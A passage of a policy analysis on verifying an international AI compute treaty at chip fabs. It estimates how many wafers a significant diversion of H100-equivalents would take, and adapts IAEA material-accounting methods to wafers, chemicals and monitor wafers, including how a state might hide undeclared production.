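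Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit at 10^20. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also take 100,000 H100-equivalents as the size of a hidden cluster for training a frontier model and estimate that it would draw 150 to 200 megawatts.

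Both high-limit proposals would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Scaling up the two-year estimate, without allowing for losses from linking many chips, gives a little over a day for 10,000 H100s to reach 10^24 operations and about three years to reach 10^27. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^27 in about four months.

The number of wafers that counts as significant also depends on what inspectors could find without the fab accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if its owner isn't hiding it. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single open analysis. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner does try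 to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that searches for data centres would be reliable, and prefer to track chips from the point of production.

Searches by power draw will probably get harder as computing per megawatt rises. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on one data centre in Nebraska, the site now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt building would hold about 8,000 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028.

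Smugglers have already moved chips in these quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Two of the alleged cases, neither yet proven in court, involve more than 100,000 each. The chips were diverted after leaving the fab, so fab accounts would not have caught them, but the cases suggest that someone could find buyers for an undeclared batch of 100,000.

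For a treaty that bans runs above 10^27 operations, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable significant quantity, since a cluster of 10,000 would need about three years to exceed that limit. For a treaty with the 10^24 limit, 10,000 is a plausible choice because satellites start to miss clusters below about that size, although 1,000 H100s could still finish a banned run in 12 days.

### From chips to wafers

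The silicon chip at the centre of an accelerator is called a die. The usual formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the size assumed here for the H100, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

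Some of these dies have defects. If defects land at random, averaging D per square centimetre, the Poisson yield model gives the share of dies with none as e^(−S × D), where S is the die area in square centimetres. Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the share is e^(−0.814), or 44 percent, which leaves about 28 defect-free dies per wafer.

Chip companies can sell many of the defective dies. An accelerator die contains many copies of the same computing unit, so the designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly fewer working units. If we assume that these units take up four-fifths of the die and that the design tolerates one faulty unit, 73 percent of dies are usable, or about 46 per wafer. The true number for any product is between 28 and 63, and fabs keep it private. A fab could also understate its yield to hide good dies.

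Epoch AI uses a similar calculation to estimate how many wafers AI chips consume. It leaves out a 3 mm ring at the wafer's edge, which reduces the count to about 60 dies per wafer, and assumes that 50 to 85 percent of dies made at advanced fabs work. It also allows for the loss of 1 to 5 percent of finished dies in an established packaging process. With these figures, 100,000 H100s would take about 2,000 to 3,500 wafers. The table uses the wider limits of 63 and 28 usable dies per wafer, and a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month.

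| H100s diverted | Wafers, if every die is usable | Wafers, if only perfect dies are | Share of a year's wafer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.6 | under 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 160 | 360 | 0.03–0.06% |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 0.3–0.6% |

Sixteen H100s come from part of a single wafer, so inspectors could not detect their loss through material accounting and would have to follow individual wafers and chips. The fab would take two to five hours to start enough wafers for 10,000 H100s, and one to two days to start enough for 100,000.

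By the 3.29 rule, an annual account of a bulk input would need a sigma of about 0.08 to 0.18 percent of the year's consumption to detect the diversion of wafers for 100,000 H100s. Even the IAEA's best figure, for uranium enrichment, is 0.2 percent. Detecting a diversion of wafers for 10,000 H100s would require a sigma ten times smaller.

The assumed fab size may be too small. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, shipped about 576,000 wafers of its 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025, based on its revenue. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants probably support that process. If so, each handles about 64,000 to 96,000 wafers a month, and a given diversion is a smaller share of its output than the assumed fab size implies. A state with several fabs could also take a few hundred wafers from each.

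If inspectors could tell AI wafers from the rest, however, the diverted wafers would be a larger share of those they had to account for. The four largest US designers of AI chips used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the others went into phones, computers and networking equipment. At a fab with the same mix, 1,600 to 3,600 wafers would be about 2 to 5 percent of the AI wafers.

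### Newer chips take fewer wafers

NVIDIA's newest accelerator, Rubin, was moving into mass production in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). SemiAnalysis describes it as two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The standard limit is 858 mm². At that size, and with the same assumed defect density, a wafer holds about 59 dies, of which 25 are perfect. Each wafer yields 12 accelerators if only perfect dies are usable and 29 if all of them are. These figures leave out the small extra chips that handle Rubin's connections.

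SemiAnalysis gives Rubin's speed as 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, about 3.5 times that of its predecessor, the GB200. The gain is the same on 8-bit numbers but only about 1.6 times on 16-bit numbers. If the GB200's speed halves each time the length of the numbers doubles, Rubin does about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which equals the speed of 4 H100s. On 8-bit numbers it equals almost 9.

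Scher and colleagues' draft allows either answer because it defines an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The two definitions agree for the H100, but for Rubin they differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates use 8-bit speed. A treaty would have to choose one measure before anyone could calculate how many wafers its significant quantity represents.

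Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked thin memory dies. Epoch AI takes a stack's footprint to be 11 by 11 mm, so by the same formula a wafer holds about 523 memory dies. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, assumed here to be five stacks of eight dies. Rubin has eight stacks and 288 gigabytes, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*, and would need 96 dies if each stack has 12 layers. The memory column below is a minimum because it is calculated as if every memory die works and leaves out the base layer under each stack.

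| Chips making up 100,000 H100-equivalents | Accelerators | Logic wafers | Share of a year's starts | Memory wafers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 1,600–3,600 | 0.3–0.6% | 7,600 |
| Rubin, by 16-bit speed | 25,000 | 840–2,000 | 0.14–0.33% | 4,500 |
| Rubin, by 8-bit speed | 11,300 | 380–900 | 0.06–0.15% | 2,100 |

Rubin chips take a quarter to half as many logic wafers as H100s to provide the same computing capacity. An account that could barely detect the diversion of 100,000 H100-equivalents when the fab made H100s would miss the same amount in Rubins. Inspectors would have to improve their measurements with each generation of chips or accept a larger significant quantity. If training methods also improve, the amount of computing that matters will fall.

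Inspectors can also look for diversion by tracking memory wafers. Making undeclared accelerators takes several memory wafers for every logic wafer, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The four US designers bought about 90 percent of it by value in 2025, so a large undeclared order would be harder to disguise as one from a legitimate customer. But a state can stockpile memory before the accounting begins. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US restrictions cut off most of that trade. At five stacks each, that would be enough for 1.4 million H100s, if the stacks were of a suitable type.

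### How quickly inspectors would need to know

For chips, the equivalent of the IAEA's conversion times is the time from diversion to a working cluster. An undeclared wafer would first spend the assumed three months in the fab. Epoch AI then allows ten weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight. A wafer that enters production today would therefore become a usable accelerator in a little over five months, compared with at most three weeks for separated plutonium.

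Inspectors would have less time if somebody removed finished wafers at the end of the line, because only the ten weeks needed to turn them into accelerators would remain. Scher and colleagues' draft has governments update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. If inspectors closed fab accounts on that schedule, a wafer removed just after one balance could be a working accelerator almost three weeks before the next. With monthly balances, they would have about six weeks to investigate. A month is therefore a sensible timeliness goal for fabs, and is also the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium.

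With 100,000 H100s, a training run would take months to reach a 10^27 limit, which would give governments extra time to act, but only a few hours to reach the 10^24 limit.

Short balance periods help less than they would at a nuclear plant, because a fab uses the chemicals for each wafer gradually. Suppose a fab starts 3,600 undeclared wafers in one month. That is 7 percent of the month's starts, but the fab would take three months to use the resist and gases for them. In the busiest month it would use only about 2.4 percent more than declared, or 1.1 percent if 1,600 wafers were enough for a significant diversion. To detect this under the 3.29 rule, the account's sigma would have to be 0.3 to 0.7 percent of monthly consumption. Counting blank wafers avoids this problem, because the whole extra batch leaves the fab's store of blanks when production starts.

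## What a chip plant would declare and where it would be measured

Only the wafers in a fab can be balanced the way nuclear material is, because resist, acids and most process gases leave as waste. For each of these consumables, the account would instead compare the amount the fab used with the amount its declared production should have required.

The wafer account is the formula for MUF with wafers in place of kilograms:

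missing wafers = (opening stock + received − shipped − scrapped) − closing stock

The stock includes blanks in the store, work in process and finished wafers that haven't left yet. Every wafer is an identifiable item, so the formula should give zero. But it can also give zero while the fab makes undeclared wafers, because blanks brought in off the books and sent out off the books as finished wafers appear on neither side of the formula. Making those wafers still uses resist, gases and acids, and the consumable accounts are meant to detect that use.

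### The residual

For each consumable, the residual is the amount the fab used minus the amount its declared output implies:

R = P − ΔS − Σ (W × L × c)

where

- P is the amount received during the period,
- ΔS is the closing stock minus the opening stock,
- W is the number of wafers of one product,
- L is the number of layers on that product that use the input,
- c is the declared consumption ratio, per wafer and layer,
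- and Σ adds the results for all products.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab starts the month with 20,000 litres of a cleaning chemical, receives 130,000 and ends with 23,000. It has used 127,000 litres. It declares 30,000 wafers of product A, each with 70 layers that take 0.04 litres per layer, and 20,000 wafers of product B, each with 40 layers that take 0.05 litres per layer. Product A should have taken 84,000 litres and product B 40,000. The residual is 3,000 litres, or 2.4 percent of the expected use. That is enough for about 1,070 undeclared wafers of product A or 1,500 of product B, and inspectors can't tell which from the residual alone.

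The number of wafers in the formula is hard to define because a wafer spends about three months in the fab. Suppose a fab suddenly raises its wafer starts from 30,000 a month to 36,000. If each wafer's steps are spread evenly over the three months, the machines do about 31,000 wafers' worth of layers in the first month of the increase. Inspectors would overestimate that month's chemical use by 16 percent if they counted wafers started, and underestimate it by 3 percent if they counted wafers finished. The fab should instead declare how many wafers went through each layer during the period. Fabs already log these movements because they have to know where every batch is.

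Some material use doesn't depend on the number of wafers. Machines purge their pipes, clean their chambers and throw away the first drops from a nozzle even when production is slow. If 10 percent of a fab's use of a gas is fixed in this way and production falls by 30 percent, use per wafer rises by 4.3 percent, and the fab will show a positive residual although nobody has done anything wrong. Production can change enough to matter. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that the industry ran above 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, well above typical levels.

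A fab should separately declare its fixed use, the material its machines consume regardless of output, and inspectors should subtract it from the total. They can treat monitor wafers as one more product, with their own number of layers and their own ratio. An operator could hide undeclared wafers by overstating either entry. Inspectors could check the fixed use by reading a machine's meters while it idles.

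Inspectors would also have to measure the consumption ratio themselves, without relying on the fab's total purchases. They could pick a batch at random, watch it go through a machine and read the meter before and after. The ratio would vary more from batch to batch for some inputs than for others.

### Hidden wafers or missing chemicals

A positive residual has at least two suspicious explanations. The fab may have made wafers it didn't declare, or somebody may have taken the chemical out of the building, perhaps to supply a secret fab. In both cases, more of the chemical is gone than the declared wafers account for, so the residual rises.

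Meters at the machines can separate the two. Call the amount drawn from stock S, the total of the machine meters M, and the amount the declared wafers should have needed E. Then

R = S − E = (S − M) + (M − E)

S − M is the amount that left the stock but never reached a machine. M − E is the amount that machines used beyond what the declared wafers needed. In the example above, S is 127,000 litres and E is 124,000. If the meters total 126,900 litres, nearly all of the excess went through the machines, and inspectors should look for undeclared wafers or a ratio that is too low. If the meters total 124,100, then 2,900 litres disappeared between the tank and the machines, and inspectors should look for a leak, an unrecorded flush or a theft.

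The meters help explain a residual but don't make one easier to detect. If every meter reads 0.5 percent high, M rises by about 630 litres, and S − M falls and M − E rises by the same amount, so the residual doesn't change. Inspectors can remove most of this error from M − E by measuring the consumption ratio on the same meters, because then E is too high by the same percentage, but the error in S − M would remain.

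An operator could still mislead inspectors. If a machine that isn't on the declared list draws from the pipes, the chemical it uses to make wafers will look stolen. To hide a theft, an operator could run chemical through an idle machine and collect it from the drain, which would look like extra production. Either would leave a positive residual, giving inspectors a reason to walk through the plant with a list of its machines.

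### Where to draw the boundaries

Nobody has published a set of material balance areas for a fab, so the layout below is an illustration that follows the IAEA's rules. In its glossary, the agency suggests dividing a bulk plant into several areas, for example by separating the storage and assembly of discrete items from the processing of loose material. In a fab, this would put bottles and blank wafers in one area and tanks and pipes in another.

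| Area | What the fab would declare | Where inspectors would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | Blank wafers by serial number; bottles, drums and cylinders received, issued, returned and expired | Loading dock and store door, with periodic counts |
| Gas and chemical supply | Tanker deliveries, tank levels, gas made on site, flushes and spills | Tank gauges, and a main meter on each line into the cleanroom |
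| Cleanroom | Machines; wafers of each product through each layer; consumption ratios; fixed use; monitor wafers; rework and scrap | Meters at the machines, and wafer counts on the transport track |
| Test-wafer reclaim | Used monitor wafers received, cleaned, returned and thrown away | Counts at the entrance and exit |
| Shipping | Finished wafers by product class and destination; samples and scrap sent out | Gate counts, compared with the packaging plant's receipts |

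Reclaim needs its own area because fabs reuse monitor wafers. Workers or an outside firm strip off the films, polish the surface and return the wafer looking almost new. Without a boundary around this step, the same wafer could be counted as a new blank each time it came back. Someone could also declare that a reclaimed wafer had been thrown away and then use it. When an outside firm does the work, the accounts would have to cover its plant too.

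Large companies also keep materials in rented warehouses, laboratories and pilot lines. The IAEA groups scattered locations that hold little nuclear material into a "catch-all" area with a single account. The same arrangement would suit a chip company's outlying sites, as long as they hold only small amounts.

At a nuclear plant the operator cleans out the equipment for the annual inventory, but a fab runs continuously and can't stop for one. The operator would instead have to read all the tanks and meters at a chosen moment and take the position of every wafer from the production logs. Inspectors would check the logs against a sample of wafer carriers. The liquid in the pipes is less of a problem than plutonium hold-up, because the pipes stay full and the amount in them is about the same at the start and end of the period, so it cancels out. When the fab adds machines or opens a new line,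 the amount no longer cancels, and the operator would have to declare the difference as a change in stock.

The IAEA's bookkeeping rules would transfer to a fab with little change. Under these rules, operators record how they calibrated their instruments, the random and systematic errors they derived, and what they did to find the cause of any accidental loss. A discard counts only if somebody measured it or estimated it from measurements, and a correction must identify the earlier entry it changes. The rule on discards would matter most in a fab, because an operator who could report a flushed tank months later, with whatever volume was convenient, could explain away any residual.

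The fab would also have to list its stock at the end of each period. In nuclear safeguards this is the physical inventory listing, an itemized report of the type, quantity, location and form of all the material in an area, with changes since the last report (Krawec 2026). In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. For this one she suggests an inventory of the hardware in a data centre, which companies would file privately. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to require it, and a fab listing would face the same obstacle.

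### Matching deliveries with suppliers' records

An operator can bring the residual to zero by leaving some deliveries undeclared. In the example, the fab received 130,000 litres. If it had declared only 127,000, the residual would be 127,000 − 3,000 − 124,000 = 0, and the account would not reveal the 1,070 hidden wafers. The undeclared 3,000 litres would appear only in the seller's records.

Comparing the shipper's and receiver's records gives the shipper/receiver difference, the figure that revealed the THORP leak. The IAEA also adds up these differences over several periods to detect a small shortfall repeated in every delivery. For a fab, inspectors would match bottles, drums and cylinders by serial number and compare tanker loads by weight.

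The IAEA already does something similar for non-nuclear materials. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state must report, states tell the agency when they export more than 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite, or heavy water containing more than 200 kg of deuterium, to any one country in 12 months. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm that it received the material. Like resist, these materials don't end up in the final product. States report them because a reactor that makes plutonium may need them.

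Matching would work best for inputs that come from a few independent suppliers, preferably abroad, since customs records would then provide a third set of figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), based on a survey of US chip firms, gives a rough idea of which inputs these are. Firms worried most about getting bare wafers, gases and wet chemicals from domestic sources. They named 78 different chemicals, led by sulfuric acid and isopropyl alcohol, and the purest forms of both are heavily imported. Nitrogen was among the most frequent concerns for gases, but a fab can make it on site by separating air. Inspectors would then have no supplier records to check and would have to rely on a meter at the separation plant.

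The hardest condition to meet is that suppliers be independent of the fabs they supply. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, controls firms that make fab materials and equipment as well as firms that make chips. If a supplier and a fab have the same owner, both can leave out the same delivery and their records will still match. Inspectors would then need to audit the supplier as well, and compare its production with all of its shipments. This would mean inspecting chemical plants for photoresist, and the firms that slice and polish blank wafers. The extension to the scheme would be modest, because far fewer firms make these products than buy them.

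Even honest records of shipments and receipts won't match exactly. Some deliveries are on the road when the period closes, distributors buy large lots and sell smaller ones, and fabs return faulty drums. Serial numbers solve most of this, because inspectors can look for a missing drum in the next period's receipts. For bulk liquids and gases, inspectors can compare yearly totals, which should match more closely than monthly ones.

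### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

Material can also cross a boundary that the accounts have put in the wrong place, as could happen at two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge. One is blacklisted and works on advanced logic. The other can import equipment fairly freely because it declares that it runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis reasonably suspects from the layout that production flows between them, but it has no count of wafers that have crossed.

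Suppose inspectors kept accounts only for the blacklisted building. The fab could declare 14,000 wafers with 70 layers each and send them over the bridge for 10 of those layers. All 14,000 would come back, so the wafer account would balance. But the building would have used materials for only 60 layers per wafer, while the declaration implied 70. The difference, 140,000 layers' worth of materials, would be enough to make 2,000 undeclared 70-layer wafers and still leave a residual of zero.

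The fab could also start undeclared wafers in the unmonitored building and move them to the monitored one only for the steps that need the advanced machines. If 3,600 such wafers each spent 10 of their 70 layers in the monitored building, they would add only as much to its residual as about 514 complete wafers. Inspectors who could reliably detect 3,600 hidden wafers made entirely in the monitored building might well miss them.

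Inspectors could put both buildings in one area, or give each its own account and treat the bridge as a key measurement point. The IAEA's rules allow several areas, even at separate sites, to be combined into one when that suits its verification. One area is simpler and removes the need to measure wafers crossing the bridge. But if the buildings are equally large, it covers twice as much material as either building alone, and if the main errors are systematic, the smallest detectable diversion in wafers also doubles. Separate accounts avoid this only if inspectors can identify every wafer crossing the bridge and know which layers it received in each building.

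The accounting boundary should include every place unfinished wafers can reach, whatever companies or regulators call the buildings. SemiAnalysis gives other examples of why names and ownership are a poor guide. Pengjin, a start-up that isn't on the blacklist, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic chips. Buyers can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. The same could happen with drums of resist, which is another reason to include warehouses in the accounts. A state would have to tell inspectors whenever it connected two buildings or built a new one next to a declared fab.

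### What the declarations would give away

Chipmakers would object, with some justification, that these numbers are among their most valuable secrets. The number of layers and the gas used on each one reveal a lot about how a fab makes its chips. Resist use per layer shows how often the fab has to strip a misprinted wafer and redo the layer. The wafer account shows what share of wafers survive production, which is 98 percent if a fab starts 50,000 and scraps 1,000.

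The accounts don't require the more sensitive yield figure, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. The residual depends on how many wafers went through each layer, and a wafer full of defective chips takes as much resist as a perfect one. Inspectors would need the yield only to convert wafers into chips, for example to enforce a cap on the number of chips a country makes. Setting the cap in wafers would remove that need.

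A dispute in 2021 gives some idea of how companies would react. During the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) put 13 questions to chipmakers and their suppliers and another 13 to buyers. Chipmakers were asked for their sales, the top three customers for products with the largest backlogs, and their inventories of finished, in-progress and inbound product, measured in days. Answering was voluntary, but Leonard (2021) reported in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* that the government was considering using a Cold War law to compel answers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted the data partly to find out whether anyone was hoarding chips.

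The reaction in Taiwan and South Korea to the US request for supply-chain data was hostile. TSMC's general counsel said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said its chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent, and an investor went to court to stop TSMC from naming its customers to foreign governments. South Korea's trade ministry complained that the request covered "a number of operational secrets", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request*.

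*US pressures Samsung, chipmakers to disclose key internal data* (Park, 2021) quotes an industry official who said that disclosing yields would reveal a company's technology level and weaken its position in price negotiations. Another official feared that the US government might leak the data to American companies such as Intel. The published questions didn't cover yield, so part of the alarm was about what the request might lead to. Inventories were a more direct concern, because customers who know a chipmaker has a lot of unsold stock will push for lower prices. The Japan Times (2021) also reported fears in China that Washington would use the answers to sanction Chinese firms.

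Most of the companies eventually answered but left out some information. Samsung gave no customer information because its contracts didn't allow it, according to The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). The Israeli chipmaker Tower withheld its backlog, product attributes and recent sales, citing agreements with customers. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) reports that the packaging company ASE left most of the public form blank and attached a data sheet that the public couldn't open.

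The U.S. Department of Commerce nevertheless said it was satisfied with the quantity and quality of the more than 150 responses, although it would go back to companies whose answers were incomplete. It published medians, including one showing that buyers' inventories of scarce chips had fallen from 40 days to less than 5, and named the chip types in shortest supply.

The companies objected most to questions about customers and sales, which a fab account doesn't need. Chipmakers were asked only one question about materials, which was whether they had changed their purchasing of materials or equipment in the past three years. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about how they would treat a request for consumption ratios. They might well resist that request more, since a ratio describes the process itself, but they might resist it less if an international body collected the data and no government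 with its own chip industry saw it.

### Ways to keep the numbers confidential

The simplest protection would be to declare groups of products instead of individual ones, with one average ratio for each group. This is less accurate whenever the mix within a group changes. In the earlier example, product A takes 2.8 litres per wafer and product B takes 2.0, so with 30,000 wafers of A and 20,000 of B the average is 2.48. If the fab switches to 25,000 of each, the average falls 3.2 percent to 2.40. Inspectors who still used the old average would overestimate consumption by 4,000 litres, enough for the fab to make about 1,430 undeclared wafers of product A. Grouping would therefore be safe only for products with nearly the same ratios. Grouping makes more sense for the figures the inspectorate publishes, as it did for the Commerce Department's medians.

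A fab could also index its figures, multiplying every quantity of an input by a secret number before declaring it, so that the inspectors never see litres. The residual and its standard deviation would change by the same factor, and since the alarm depends only on their ratio, the test would work as before. But inspectors could work out the secret number by comparing the fab's receipts with its suppliers' shipments, which are in litres. The suppliers' figures would therefore have to be multiplied by the same number, probably in a sealed device that neither the fab nor the inspectors could alter.

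Even then, the individual ratios would be fairly easy to work out. Inspectors who know only that 30,000 wafers of A and 20,000 of B used 124,000 litres one month, and that 25,000 of each used 120,000 the next, can solve two equations and get 2.8 litres per wafer for A and 2.0 for B. With indexed figures, they would still learn that A takes 1.4 times as much as B. Real fabs have more products and noisier data, which makes this harder but not impossible over a few years of monthly accounts. Indexing would hide the numbers from someone who steals a single document, but it would do much less to hide them from the inspectors.

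Keeping the most sensitive records in the plant looks more promising, and nuclear law has a precedent. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a nuclear company can ask that especially sensitive information not be sent to the agency. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can examine the information. In a fab, the recipes, machine logs and ratios could stay in a locked room, where inspectors would do the calculation and leave with the residual, its uncertainty and the wafer counts. They could also take a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered it.

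This would prevent colleagues at headquarters from repeating the calculation or comparing the ratios of different fabs. The same regulation also lets the commission withhold some information from the IAEA entirely, where the safeguards agreements permit. A fab treaty shouldn't copy that provision for any information used to calculate the residual.

The IAEA also has a legal duty of secrecy. Its safeguards rules from the 1960s, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), require it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff may pass on what they learn only to the director general and to colleagues the director general has authorized. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, provides for the special areas that states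 can request around secret process steps. A fab might ask for one around its lithography machines. Inspectors would count the wafers and resist bottles going in and out without seeing the recipes. But they would have no meters inside, so they could not tell hidden wafers from removed resist in that area.

A duty of secrecy reassures companies only if they trust the people bound by it, and few rivals in the chip industry do. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing, though for checking that nobody has tampered with chips rather than for material accounts. A neutral body would ease the fear that data might reach Intel, but its employees could still later work for a chipmaker. Keeping records on site limits what any one of them could take with them.

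Customer contracts would be less of an obstacle than they were in 2021, when Samsung and Tower were answering a voluntary request and the contracts gave them a reason to leave information out. A treaty would bind the state, which could pass a law overriding such contracts. Governments already have some powers of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out its 2023 survey under the Defense Production Act, which Raimondo had threatened to use in 2021, and its published summary groups the answers by category.

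## Wafers and masks, which can be counted one by one

Inspectors can count wafers and masks one at a time, without a meter or a consumption ratio, so the count itself should be exact. The uncertainty in these accounts comes from the categories the operator assigns. An operator can record a good wafer as scrap, or a product wafer as a test wafer, and the totals will still balance.

### How a fab keeps track of its wafers

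A laser writes an identity mark near the edge of each wafer, in a standard format that people and machines can read. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed plastic boxes that usually hold 25. The factory's tracking software, called a manufacturing execution system, stores the route for each product, assigns each box to its next machine and logs every completed step.

Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) puts the number of steps at more than 1,400. Siemens sells tracking software, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the weak points it describes would matter to inspectors too. Records can disappear when a fab splits a batch or when the software has gaps.

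These logs would be awkward for an operator to falsify. The fab's engineers use them to work out which machine spoiled a batch, so the fab would have to keep a true set as well.

The logs would also be useful long after a wafer has left the fab. Embedded Computing Design's *Accelerate Complex Chipmaking with Single Device Tracking* explains that a device is traced by following its completed path back to its origin. Inspectors who found a chip in a data centre could trace it to its wafer. If the fab had no record of that wafer, or had declared it scrapped, the inspectors would have found undeclared production.

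### The wafer balance

For the production line alone, the wafer account becomes

wafers started = shipped + scrapped + change in work in process

Monitor wafers need their own line, because a fab reuses them and never ships them as products:

new monitor wafers + returned from reclaim = sent to reclaim + discarded + change in monitor stock

The table shows one month with invented numbers.

| | Product wafers | Monitor wafers |
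|---|---|---|
| In | 50,000 started | 3,000 new and 7,000 back from reclaim |
| Out | 48,500 shipped and 1,000 scrapped | 7,300 sent to reclaim and 2,500 discarded |
| Rise in the number on hand | 500 | 200 |

Fabs also move wafers from one line to the other. If a product wafer fails partway through, workers can strip it and use it for tests. The fab would have to declare each transfer by serial number, or the same wafer could count as scrap in one line and as a new blank in the other.

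Inspectors can check most of these entries. The packaging plant receives the shipped wafers, the reclaim firm receives the used ones, and the work in process is on the factory floor. But inspectors can check the 3,500 wafers that the fab scrapped or discarded only by asking to see the pieces. At 46 usable dies per wafer, those wafers could have made about 160,000 H100s.

Commercial databases wouldn't help much in checking the declared starts. The OECD's *The chip landscape* reports that Samsung's website lists 11 generations of logic process, while one data provider lists five and another lists eight. Neither provider breaks down a fab's wafer starts by type of process. The OECD also thinks China's real capacity is probably higher than the OECD's estimate, because Chinese firms have little incentive to publish theirs. The best outside check on starts is still the records of the firms that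 sell the blank wafers.

### Hiding products among monitor wafers

Product wafers are probably easiest to hide among monitor wafers. *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (Semiconductor Digest, 2008) reports that monitor wafers are almost the same quality as product wafers. Fabs moved and tracked product wafers automatically, but workers handled monitor wafers by hand with minimal tracking. Newer fabs have probably automated more of the handling and tracking of monitor wafers.

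A monitor wafer's history is also hard to follow. Workers reuse it, downgrade it to a less demanding test, and eventually send it to be stripped and polished. According to Semiconductor Digest, one chipmaker sent out wafers carrying more than 60 micrometres of silicon layers. Those wafers had presumably been through a furnace many times.

Fabs don't publish how many monitor wafers they use, but two rough calculations give similar answers. The first starts from spending. GINECHIP, which sells reclaim services, claims that test and monitor wafers often make up 15 to 25 percent of a fab's wafer spending. An old article in Semiconductor Digest priced a new 200 mm test wafer at a little over $80 and a product-grade one at $120 to $175. If that price ratio still holds and the fab buys all its test wafers new, it uses roughly 25 to 70 of them for every 100 product wafers.

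The second calculation starts from the reclaim industry. TrendForce reported that RS Technologies, a Japanese reclaim firm, expected to process 580,000 wafers a month in 2024. FISCO's *Company Research and Analysis Report* (2019) mentions that the firm had about 40 percent of the world market for reclaimed 300 mm wafers, though this may have been a goal. If the share is right and all the firm's wafers are 300 mm, the world reclaims about 1.45 million 300 mm wafers a month. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) puts capacity at just over 10 million starts a month, or about 14 reclaimed wafers per 100 starts. The old Semiconductor Digest article says that reclaimed wafers typically make up 25 to 30 percent of the test wafers a fab uses, and as much as 70 percent at the best manufacturers. This implies 20 to 60 test wafers per 100 starts.

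Together, the two ranges imply that a fab starting 50,000 product wafers a month would use 10,000 to 35,000 monitor wafers a month. Hiding 3,600 product wafers among them over a year would add only 1 to 3 percent to the monitor count. Those 3,600 wafers would be enough for 100,000 H100s, even if only perfect dies are usable.

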